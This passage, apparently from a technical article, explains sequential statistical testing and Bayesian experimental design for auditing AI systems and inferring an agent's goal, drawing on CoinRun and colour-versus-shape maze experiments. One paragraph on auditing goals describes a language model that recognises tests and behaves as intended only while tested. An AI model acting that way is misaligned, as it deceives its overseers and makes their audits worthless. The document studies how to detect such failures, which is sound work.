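Making the standard of proof 50 times stricter only roughly doubles the number of tests, because that number grows with the logarithm of the threshold. Noise increases it much more. Near 50%, the number of tests grows with the inverse square of the distance from 50%, so an agent 1 percentage point away needs 25 times as many tests as an agent 5 points away. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) gives an upper limit of nearly the same form for audits of machine-learning systems. As a fault shrinks, the average time a betting test takes to detect it grows no faster than the inverse square of the fault's size, apart from a logarithmic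 factor.

Stopping early reduces the average number of repetitions. For the agent that picks the better of two options 60% of the time, Wald's test needs 37 on average, compared with 65 for a fixed design with about the same error rate.

A better test can reduce the number of trials needed far more than a better stopping rule can. On CoinRun levels with a randomly placed coin, where the measured pick-up rates are 71.7% and 59.1%, it takes about 80 levels to reject the coin hypothesis for an agent that ignores the coin. If the coin lies off the route and the rates are 90% and 30%, it takes about four.

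### An audit with two nulls

People who check AI products often write 10 to 50 test cases, see what goes wrong and write more cases like the ones that failed. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that this kind of search can test for a *failure mode*, which they define as a sufficiently common group of inputs (at least 5% of them, in their experiments) on which the system's average score is below a chosen threshold. The search can't estimate the system's average performance, because the auditor looks for hard cases on purpose.

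The audit tests two hypotheses at once. The *model's null* is that the system has no failure mode. Rejecting it means the auditor has found evidence of a weakness. The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's search method will settle on a failure mode within m tests. Rejecting it means the system has passed this particular audit.

The investigator can test the model's null from the first result, but can test the auditor's null only from test m onwards. Suppose the budget is 40 tests, and two audits gave identical results for the first 39. In one, the auditor moves to a failing group at test 40 and stays there, while in the other the auditor never finds one. Any rule that declares a pass before test 40 would do so equally often in both cases. If it wrongly passes at most 5% of systems in the first case, it can correctly pass at most 5% in the second. Zhou and colleagues therefore start collecting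 evidence for a pass only at test m, and continue until one of the two evidence totals reaches 20.

#### Four ways to place the bets

Their four evidence measures all multiply bets as in the coin example, but differ in how the auditor sets the stakes and when the betting starts.

| Measure | Assumed accuracy on the failing group | Betting starts |
|---|---|---|
| LR | Fixed in advance | At the first test |
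| LR-UI | Estimated from earlier results | At the first test |
| SR-LR | Fixed in advance | At every test, with part of the money |
| SR-LR-UI | Estimated from earlier results | At every test, with part of the money |

Suppose the threshold is 85% and the auditor bets that the failing group scores 65%. A wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 2.33 and a right one by 0.76, so four wrong answers in a row are enough. But if the group's true accuracy is 80%, which also counts as a failure, the evidence tends to shrink as tests accumulate. The UI versions avoid this problem by updating the assumed accuracy before each new test.

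The SR versions help an auditor who needs time to find the weak spot. After 20 right answers, the LR total has shrunk so far that it takes ten wrong answers in a row to reach 20. If the auditor instead spreads the money evenly over 40 possible starting points, six wrong answers in a row are enough, because the money set aside for later starts was not lost on the first 20 tests.

#### Science questions and clinical notes

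The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. Zhou and colleagues simulated the answers instead of questioning a real model. They assigned each group of questions an accuracy and drew right and wrong answers at random, so they knew where the failures were. In three versions, the simulated system was weak in chemistry, with an accuracy between 25% and 40% in the worst version and between 60% and 77% in the mildest. In the fourth, it had no weakness. The threshold was 85%, each audit could use up to 250 answers, and the researchers ran 100 audits for each setting.

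The adaptive auditor trained a small neural network after every answer to predict which questions the system would get wrong, then sampled from the group that looked worst. With this auditor, SR-LR-UI detected failures most often. Two auditors with sampling plans fixed in advance did much worse and frequently passed systems that had a failure mode. Each pass was accurate as a report of that audit, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the system had no failure mode.

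The fastest decisions took 15 to 25 answers. They came from an "oracle" auditor that already knew which questions the system was failing, so they show how few answers the statistical test needs once the weakness has been found. When the system had no weakness, the better auditors took longer to pass it, because they kept finding the groups where its performance was closest to failing.

The second experiment used a working system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from hospital notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, and the system agreed with them 88% of the time. This was above the 83% threshold, so the system would have passed a test of average accuracy. But agreement was below the threshold in 11 categories, and it was only 58% for identifying high-priority patients. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories,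 and SR-LR-UI again needed the fewest notes, apart from an auditor that knew some weak categories beforehand.

### From failures to goals

Zhou and colleagues tested for failures, so using their method to identify goals is an inference from their work. A natural counterpart to the model's null hypothesis is that, in every common kind of situation, the agent acts as the intended goal predicts at least, say, 85% of the time. An investigator could then look for situations where it does not, use each result to choose the next situation, and stop at 20. The guarantee on false rejections would still hold as long as each situation started with a fresh copy of the agent and an agent with the intended goal would meet the 85% threshold.

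Two misses in test B would reject the coin hypothesis without identifying the agent's goal. Moving right and heading for the end wall both predict a miss 70% of the time, so the misses don't favour either. An agent that can't jump would also miss the coin, whatever its goal.

The investigator can treat each goal on the list as a null hypothesis and remove it when the evidence against it reaches 20. After the two misses in test B, the agent might run past the column in test C twice. An agent seeking the end wall does this with probability 0.2 and one moving right with probability 0.9, so each run past the column multiplies the evidence against the wall by 4.5, and two runs bring it to 20.25. The investigator has now removed two goals using four levels. The threshold doesn't need to rise with the length of the list, because at most one goal on it is true, and removing a false goal is not an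 error. Moving right is the only goal left on the list, but it would also be left if the true goal were missing from the list and happened to produce similar behavior in both tests.

The threshold has to rise when the investigator places several bets against the same goal and stops when any one of them succeeds. With two bets, it rises from 20 to 40. The investigator can instead average the two bets' totals and keep the threshold at 20. Bharti and colleagues study this averaging method, among others.

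The warning about weak auditors applies even more strongly to goals. A language model that recognises tests may behave consistently with the intended goal only while it is being tested. The auditor will then see only passes, and a larger budget won't help unless it adds situations that look real to the model. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows the absence of failure modes if the budget is large enough and the auditor is certain to find a failure mode eventually whenever one exists, but nobody has such an auditor for the goals of a capable agent.

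### Stopping at a posterior threshold

An investigator who uses Bayes' rule might prefer to stop when the posterior probability of one goal reaches 95%. If two goals start out equally likely, this is almost the same rule, since 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The two rules differ more when one goal starts out more likely than the other.

Suppose the investigator initially believes that 90% of agents trained this way move right. The odds start at 9 to 1, so a single miss in the first level raises them to 63 to 1, and the investigator stops and labels the agent a right-mover. A coin-seeker misses in the first level 10% of the time, and another 9% of the time it first misses in the second, which is also enough to stop. Overall, the investigator will mislabel about one coin-seeker in five. But if the starting probabilities are right, only about 2% of the right-mover labels will be wrong.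 Among 1,000 agents, about 20 of the 100 coin-seekers and nearly all of the 900 right-movers will receive that label.

The posterior threshold limits the share of the investigator's conclusions that are wrong, whereas the e-process limits the share of coin-seekers that the investigator wrongly rejects. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) reports both quantities in a simulation of online experiments. When the researchers stopped as soon as the evidence reached 9, they rejected 6% of true nulls, compared with 1.8% with a fixed sample. Of their rejections, 9% were false, close to the 10% they had designed for.

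The posterior rule suits a developer who audits many similar agents and knows roughly how often each goal occurs. The e-process is better for someone with one unusual agent and no such record, because its error rate doesn't depend on a starting probability that would be little more than a guess.

An investigator who doesn't know the agent's softmax temperature may put a prior on it and average the null's predictions over a range of temperatures. Polson and colleagues explain that the resulting ratio has the e-process guarantee only on average over that range. If the agent is a coin-seeker at the noisy end, the risk of wrongly rejecting the null could be much higher. *Safe Testing* (2019) notes that some standard Bayesian methods use a prior that depends on the planned number of observations, and that stopping early with these methods is not justified even by Bayesian standards.

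Neither 5% nor 95% takes account of what a mistake costs. Polson and colleagues give the threshold that does, for an investigator who must now choose between two hypotheses:

threshold = (prior probability of the null / prior probability of the rival) × (cost of wrongly rejecting the null / cost of wrongly keeping it)

Suppose an agent's goal is equally likely to be the coin or moving right, and trusting a right-mover as a coin-seeker would be 100 times as harmful as the opposite mistake. The investigator should then treat the agent as a right-mover before running any levels, and should change that view only once the odds that it is a right-mover rather than a coin-seeker fall below 1/100, which takes at least five pick-ups.

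## When the true goal is not among the candidates

Bayes' rule divides the probability among the goals on the investigator's list, so one of them ends up most probable even if the true goal isn't there. Statisticians call it *misspecification* when no hypothesis in the set describes the agent correctly. The rules for choosing tests don't detect it, and a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how easily it happens.

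### A yellow gem or a red line

An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. The researchers then replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding mazes where the only way to the gem led through the red line. The researchers concluded that it had generalised by colour rather than shape.

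Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined this experiment and found that the agent often could not see one or both objects. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent, which made the line vanish about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. If the two vanished independently, an agent that had no preference, went to whichever object it could see, and otherwise picked at random would take the gem about 65% of the time. The red line also had a few yellow pixels on it.

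They therefore built a simpler version, with pure colours and 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends. A training run took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. Even an agent heading straight for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted taking an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

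The first 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many agents preferred it to the gem, while others still went for the gem. Neither a goal of reaching yellow things nor a goal of reaching lines explains why an agent would choose the gem over a red line but a green line over the gem.

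Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to the way a computer stores pictures. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. It can learn to find a yellow line by using the red grid, the green grid or both, and training rewards all three equally. An agent that relies on the green grid can't make out a red line against a black background, but a green line is as bright to it as the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the red grid overlooks the green line and takes the gem. The researchers think red and green lines gave such different results in the first tests because the background textures favoured some colours over others. The results were much more alike with black backgrounds.

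If this explanation is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They mostly did, but the first preference explained only 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). One agent liked the green line best, then the red line, then the yellow gem. And 100 agents trained to reach a red line on black, where only one grid could help them, split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers say they can't explain this. "It uses one colour channel" is a better hypothesis than "colour" or "shape", but it evidently doesn't explain all of the agents' behaviour.

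Because preferences depend on the seed, an investigator also can't pool tests of several copies as if they came from one agent. Averaged over many copies, the choice between green line and yellow gem would look like indifference, even though many individual copies had a strong preference. Rare copies can differ more sharply. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining good at mazes. Someone who tested 100 of them would have had an 80% chance of missing it.

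### Certainty after five choices

Suppose an investigator has only the two original hypotheses. "Colour" predicts that the agent takes the gem 90% of the time, and "shape" predicts 10%. Each time the agent takes the gem, the odds in favour of colour rise by a factor of 9, so five gems in a row give odds of 9⁵, or 59,049, to 1. The original 102 trials, with about 91 gems, would give odds of around 10⁷⁶ to 1.

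The expected information gain of another trial falls from 0.53 bits at the start to about 0.00004 bits after five gems, so an investigator guided by it would stop there.

Suppose that the agent relies on the green grid, and takes the gem 80% of the time against a red line but only 20% of the time against a green one. (These rates are invented.) A level with a green line would expose the mistake. But each of the investigator's two hypotheses makes the same prediction for a red line as for a green one, since both are lines and neither is yellow. Expected information gain is therefore the same for the two kinds of level, and the investigator has no reason to try the green one.

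The general result, which Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, take from work by Berk in 1966, is that with enough data the posterior settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence I that appeared in Box and Hill's rule. If a stands for what the agent actually does, each test shifts the log odds towards hypothesis i and away from j by an average of

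I(a, j) − I(a, i)

On red-line levels, the agent's behaviour is 0.06 bits from the colour hypothesis's predictions and 1.97 bits from the shape hypothesis's, so each test adds 1.9 bits of evidence for colour over shape. On green-line levels, each test adds 1.9 bits for shape over colour. The wrong hypothesis closest to the agent's behaviour therefore depends on which levels the investigator runs.

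Mixing the levels doesn't fix this. If the investigator picks red or green at random each time, the agent takes the gem half the time overall, and each test is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by 9. The odds pass 99 to 1 for one hypothesis or the other after nine tests on average. The mixture does leave evidence that something is wrong, but the investigator has to look for it separately, because the posterior only compares the hypotheses with one another.

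### When choosing tests makes the error larger

When the hypothesis set leaves out the truth, tests chosen to be informative can lead to worse predictions than tests spread over the whole range. Sloman and colleagues call this *active learning bias*. In one of their examples, an investigator mistakes a curve for a straight line. To adapt this to goals, suppose each test reveals, with some noise, how much a mouse values an amount x of cheese between 0 and 1. The true value is x², but the investigator considers only straight lines, βx. Changing β affects the result most at x = 1, so a test there always has the highest expected information gain. The investigator therefore tests only x = 1 and concludes that β = 1.

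Tests spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have given β = 0.75. Over all amounts of cheese, the average squared error of the predictions is 0.0125 with the even spread and 0.033 with the chosen tests. If the investigator had considered curves of the right kind, βx², either set of tests would have led to the right answer, so lopsided tests do harm only when the model is wrong.

Sloman and colleagues found in simulations that this bias grew with the degree of misspecification and shrank when the model's assumed noise was higher. Both findings also held in a simulated experiment on learning preferences. However, assuming more noise means the investigator needs more tests to reach a conclusion. The linear case also shows that adaptation isn't the cause of the bias, because the best tests for linear models don't depend on earlier results, and a fixed test suite computed in advance would have the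 same bias.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error into three parts:

error = (error of the best hypothesis in the set) + (distance of the estimate from that hypothesis) + (a cross term)

In the cheese example, the best line has an error of 0.0125, which no choice of tests can remove. The chosen tests add 0.0208, and the cross term is 0, as always for this kind of linear model. In other models the cross term can be positive or negative, so the error from a poor estimate may add to the error from a poor hypothesis set or cancel part of it.

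### A hypothesis for "some other goal"

An investigator could add "none of these" to the list of candidate goals, but that hypothesis also needs predictions, and it is hard to say what an agent with an unknown goal would do.

Giving every outcome the same probability is the simplest option, but it makes the hypothesis too easy to beat. In the red-line levels, a coin toss predicts better than "colour" only if the agent takes the gem less than 73% of the time. The green-grid agent takes it 80% of the time, so "colour" predicts better.

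Langosco and colleagues used a mixture of aimless policies in their grid world to distinguish agents with a goal from agents without one. The mixture does not help detect an agent whose goal is missing from the list of candidates, because that agent still has a goal. The researchers' list of goals was complete because it included every square the agent could reach, but they acknowledge that it is hard in general to define useful starting probabilities over objectives.

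A more useful version updates its predictions as results come in. For example, "some other goal" could mean that the agent takes the gem at a fixed but unknown rate in each kind of level, with every rate equally likely at first. If the agent has taken the gem in k of n levels of one kind, the predicted probability that it takes the gem in the next such level is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For a kind of level that the investigator hasn't tried, the probability is one half.

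Suppose colour and shape start at 45% each and "some other goal" at 10%. After the agent takes the gem over a red line five times, colour is at 94% and the other goal at 6%. One more red-line level would give 0.0008 bits of information, but a green-line level would give 0.039 bits, about 50 times as much, because the probability of the agent taking the gem there is 0.9 under colour and 0.5 under the other goal. The score previously rated the two levels equally, but it now favours the green-line level, which exposes the mistake. If the agent then takes the green line four times in five, "some other goal" rises to 96%.

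The starting figure of 10% is arbitrary, and the investigator has to decide beforehand which levels count as different kinds. Someone who classed every level as "a line against a gem" would have got no extra score for the green line. Even with a posterior of 96% for "some other goal", the investigator still has to work out what the goal is.

### Checking whether the best hypothesis predicts well

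An investigator can also keep the same list of hypotheses and check each one against the results. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, point out that a posterior measures how likely the hypotheses are relative to one another, not whether any of them is correct. They propose testing a single hypothesis by itself.

The program records the agent's actions and, at each step, samples a simulated action from the hypothesis. It scores the real and simulated sequences, for instance by the probability the hypothesis assigns to each action, and takes the difference. It then simulates about 50 more sequences to estimate how large a difference to expect by chance, and rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below 0.01.

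In 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, the agent acted on random probabilities that changed at every step. With suitable scores, the program was right nearly 100% of the time, whether the agent had 2 actions or 20, and each step took less than 10 milliseconds. A score based only on how often each action occurred did badly at catching wrong hypotheses, because the action frequencies of any two random agents converge over a long run.

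A similar check works in the maze. Suppose the agent took the gem in all five red-line levels and in one of five green-line levels. Colour predicted about nine gems in ten levels, and the probability of six or fewer is 0.013, just above the 0.01 threshold, so colour passes. On the green-line levels alone, the probability of one gem or none is 0.0005, so colour fails. Shape fails on the red-line levels, where the probability of the agent taking all five gems is 0.00001 under that hypothesis. When every hypothesis on the list has failed, the investigator has good evidence that the list does not include the true goal.

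The check can only catch errors that the tests reveal. On the original 102 trials, the colour hypothesis would have passed easily, because it predicted 90% gems and the agent took 89%. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found the same problem with agents that reacted to another player. If that player never made certain moves, the agent never showed how it would have responded, and hypotheses that were wrong only about those responses went undetected. Having the other player move at random improved accuracy greatly when the agents followed decision trees, but less when they were neural networks, some of which differed only slightly from the hypothesis.

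The investigator's behaviour can make the mistake permanent. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) defines sets of hypotheses that can lead a learner into an endless cycle, in which it believes its actions are right but the task requires different ones.

#### Treating noise as a warning

Robots that learn from people face the same problem. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person pushing a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table. The robot has no hypothesis about distance from the table, so a standard method would take the push as evidence for one of the goals the robot does consider.

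Bobu and colleagues let the robot estimate the person's noise level along with the goal. They measure noise by the inverse of the softmax temperature, which is high when the person's actions fit the goal well. If it is low for every goal, none of the candidates explains the actions well, and the robot can give them less weight. They tested this with recorded demonstrations and in a study where people physically corrected a robot arm.

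In the maze, the method would work on a mixture of levels but fail on red-line levels alone. Over equal numbers of red-line and green-line levels, the agent follows colour and shape half the time each, so neither hypothesis predicts its choices better than chance. On red-line levels it follows colour 80% of the time, so it looks like an agent that seeks yellow things and sometimes makes mistakes. Bobu and colleagues describe this weakness and expect it to be worse with a large hypothesis set, which is more likely to contain a goal that roughly explains any one action. Eventually no single goal will explain all the actions, but only if the person's actions are varied enough.

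### Reserving some tests for coverage

Each of these checks depends on tests that an information criterion may not choose. An investigator can therefore reserve some tests and pick them at random, as when measuring carryover, but draw them from the situations in which the agent will work. The results also give a fair estimate of how often the leading hypothesis predicts correctly.

The number of random tests to reserve depends on how often a random situation would reveal the missing goal. If half of all situations would reveal it, eight random tests will almost certainly include one that does. If only a tenth would, eight tests have a 57% chance of including one, and it takes 22 to reach 90%. If the list of candidates was complete after all, chosen tests could mostly have answered the same questions faster than the reserved ones.

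Tang and colleagues build coverage into the score itself. For a test t they compute

score(t) = EIG(t) × [1 − λ M(earlier tests and t) / M(earlier tests)]

where M measures how far the collection of tests differs from the situations the investigator cares about, and λ sets how much that matters. Take λ = 0.5. A test worth 0.5 bits that leaves the mismatch as it was scores 0.25, while a test worth 0.35 bits that halves it scores 0.26, so the investigator runs the less informative one.

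A second version of the score also favours *de-amplifying* tests, which are likely to shift the estimate in a direction that offsets the model's error. Identifying these tests exactly would require knowing the truth, so the method trains a stand-in model that fits the results so far but disagrees with the current estimate. It then favours tests where the two models differ most.

In one experiment, Tang and colleagues fitted a straight line to data from a quadratic curve. Adding coverage to the standard score gave lower error than either random tests or the standard score alone, and adding de-amplification lowered it further. The combined score also had the lowest error in two other experiments, locating the sources of a signal and tracking a drug in the blood. Its tests in those two experiments were the least representative of any method's, so coverage alone can't explain its success.

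This method needs a description of the situations that matter, and the investigator has to set λ and the threshold for disagreement. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) later tested it in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, using a drug experiment with outliers and a wrong noise model. Its error was so much higher than the other methods' that they left it off the main chart. The method was designed for cases where the assumed kind of curve is wrong, so it may protect poorly against bad data.

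### Learning less from each result

Other researchers keep the list of hypotheses and change how much weight each result gets. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of test as a game against nature, an opponent that tries to make the test as uninformative as possible. Nature may change the process that generates the results, but only within a fixed Kullback–Leibler distance of the assumed model. The investigator picks the test that is most informative in the worst case.

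When they solve the game, the right update turns out to be Bayes' rule with each prediction raised to a power α between 0 and 1:

new probability ∝ old probability × (prediction)^α

A lower α means less trust in the model, and α = 1 gives the ordinary rule. α also changes the score used to choose tests. When α is close to 1, the score is roughly the expected information gain minus (1 − α)/2 times the variance of the gain, so if two tests have the same expected gain, the one whose gain varies less scores higher.

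With α = 0.5, each gem in the maze multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 9, so five gems give 243 to 1 instead of 59,049 to 1. With α = 0.115, five gems give only 3.5 to 1, and it takes 19 gems in a row to pass 99 to 1, compared with 3 under the ordinary rule. The colour hypothesis still leads, because raising all the predictions to the same power never changes which hypothesis is ahead if they start out equally likely. Lowering α therefore gives the investigator more time to notice the mistake but doesn't help detect it.

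Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on two problems with slightly wrong models. The first was to estimate a straight line from measurements with more extreme errors than the model assumed. The second was to divide people between two versions of something, such as a web page, and estimate how often people respond to each. The response rates varied more than the model allowed. The table gives the typical error of the estimates over 10,000 simulated experiments.

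| α | Line, random tests | Line, chosen tests | Two versions, random split | Two versions, chosen split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary Bayes) | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.487 | 0.591 | 0.256 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| 0.237 | 0.522 | 0.253 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

For the line, choosing the tests well removed most of the error even under the ordinary rule, and lowering α added little. For the two versions, the ordinary score did little better than a random split, but lowering α cut the error by a third. In both problems, the ordinary posteriors were also badly overconfident, and lowering α reduced the overconfidence.

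In a further comparison with 100 people, the ordinary score put 41 in one group and 59 in the other. At α = 0.147, where the error was lowest, the robust score put all 100 in the same group. The average error could still be low because the simulated response rates came from the distribution that the method assumed, so its estimate for the untested version was reasonable. A design that never tests half of the options is a bad one for an investigator who suspects that the list of goals is incomplete. Abdulsamad and colleagues say that the worst-case approach may be too conservative, and that experimenters must choose α before seeing any data, according to how much they trust the model.

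#### Discounting surprising results

Barlas and colleagues replace the prediction in Bayes' rule with a *loss*, a number for how badly a hypothesis fits a result. The update multiplies each hypothesis's probability by exp(−ω × loss), where ω sets how fast the investigator learns. One choice of loss gives the same power rule as above. Another gives little weight to results far from what the investigator expected. They score the tests with the same loss they use in the update.

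Four simulated experiments each tested the method with the right model, with outliers and with the wrong noise model. The one closest to identifying a goal inferred how an agent valued goods from 10 choices, each between two baskets. With the power rule and ω = 0.6, the error was low in all three conditions. In the drug experiment, where half the results could be outliers, combining robust scoring with robust updating usually did best, and robust updating did less well when the standard score chose the tests. But when the model was right, the robust method learned more slowly than the standard one and did worse. There is little guidance on setting ω before any data exist.

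Discounting surprising results is especially risky when the true goal is missing from the list. The best evidence that the list is wrong comes from the green-line levels, where an agent thought to prefer yellow keeps choosing the line. A loss that treats unexpected results as contamination would give that evidence the least weight. Such a loss suits an investigator who trusts the list of goals but distrusts the data, for instance because some runs crashed or a camera mislabelled them.

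### Learning what the model lacks

The remaining approach corrects the model during the experiment. *Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* (Yang, Chen and Wu, 2025) applies it to finding the source of a pollutant spreading through a moving fluid. The method took five concentration measurements, choosing each location in turn. The simulator assumed the wrong formula for how the emission falls off with distance from the source. Yang and colleagues added a small neural network with 37 adjustable weights to represent the difference between the simulator and reality.

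At each stage, the method chooses the most informative measurement given the current correction, updates the probabilities of the possible locations, and then adjusts the network so that the most likely locations fit the new measurement better. The region of high probability closed in on the true source over the first three stages with the correction, but didn't include the source without it.

Then it moved away again, because the third measurement was good for locating the source but poor for training the correction, and the resulting bias carried over into stages four and five. When the researchers used a different third measurement, the last two stages came out well. They suggest checking each measurement first by using it to update a collection of slightly different corrections. If the corrections hardly change, the measurement contains little information about the model's error, and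 the investigator should skip the adjustment.

The method kept its 37 weights under control partly because physics fixed the rest of the simulator, but nothing similar constrains a goal hypothesis. A flexible correction added to "colour" could learn that the agent picks the gem over a red line but picks a green line over the gem. The investigator would then predict both kinds of level well without discovering that the agent was using one colour channel, and the prediction for a blue line would be a guess. Ramanauskas and Şimşek got further by inspecting the agent's input, writing down a new hypothesis and testing the same agents in 14 different set-ups.
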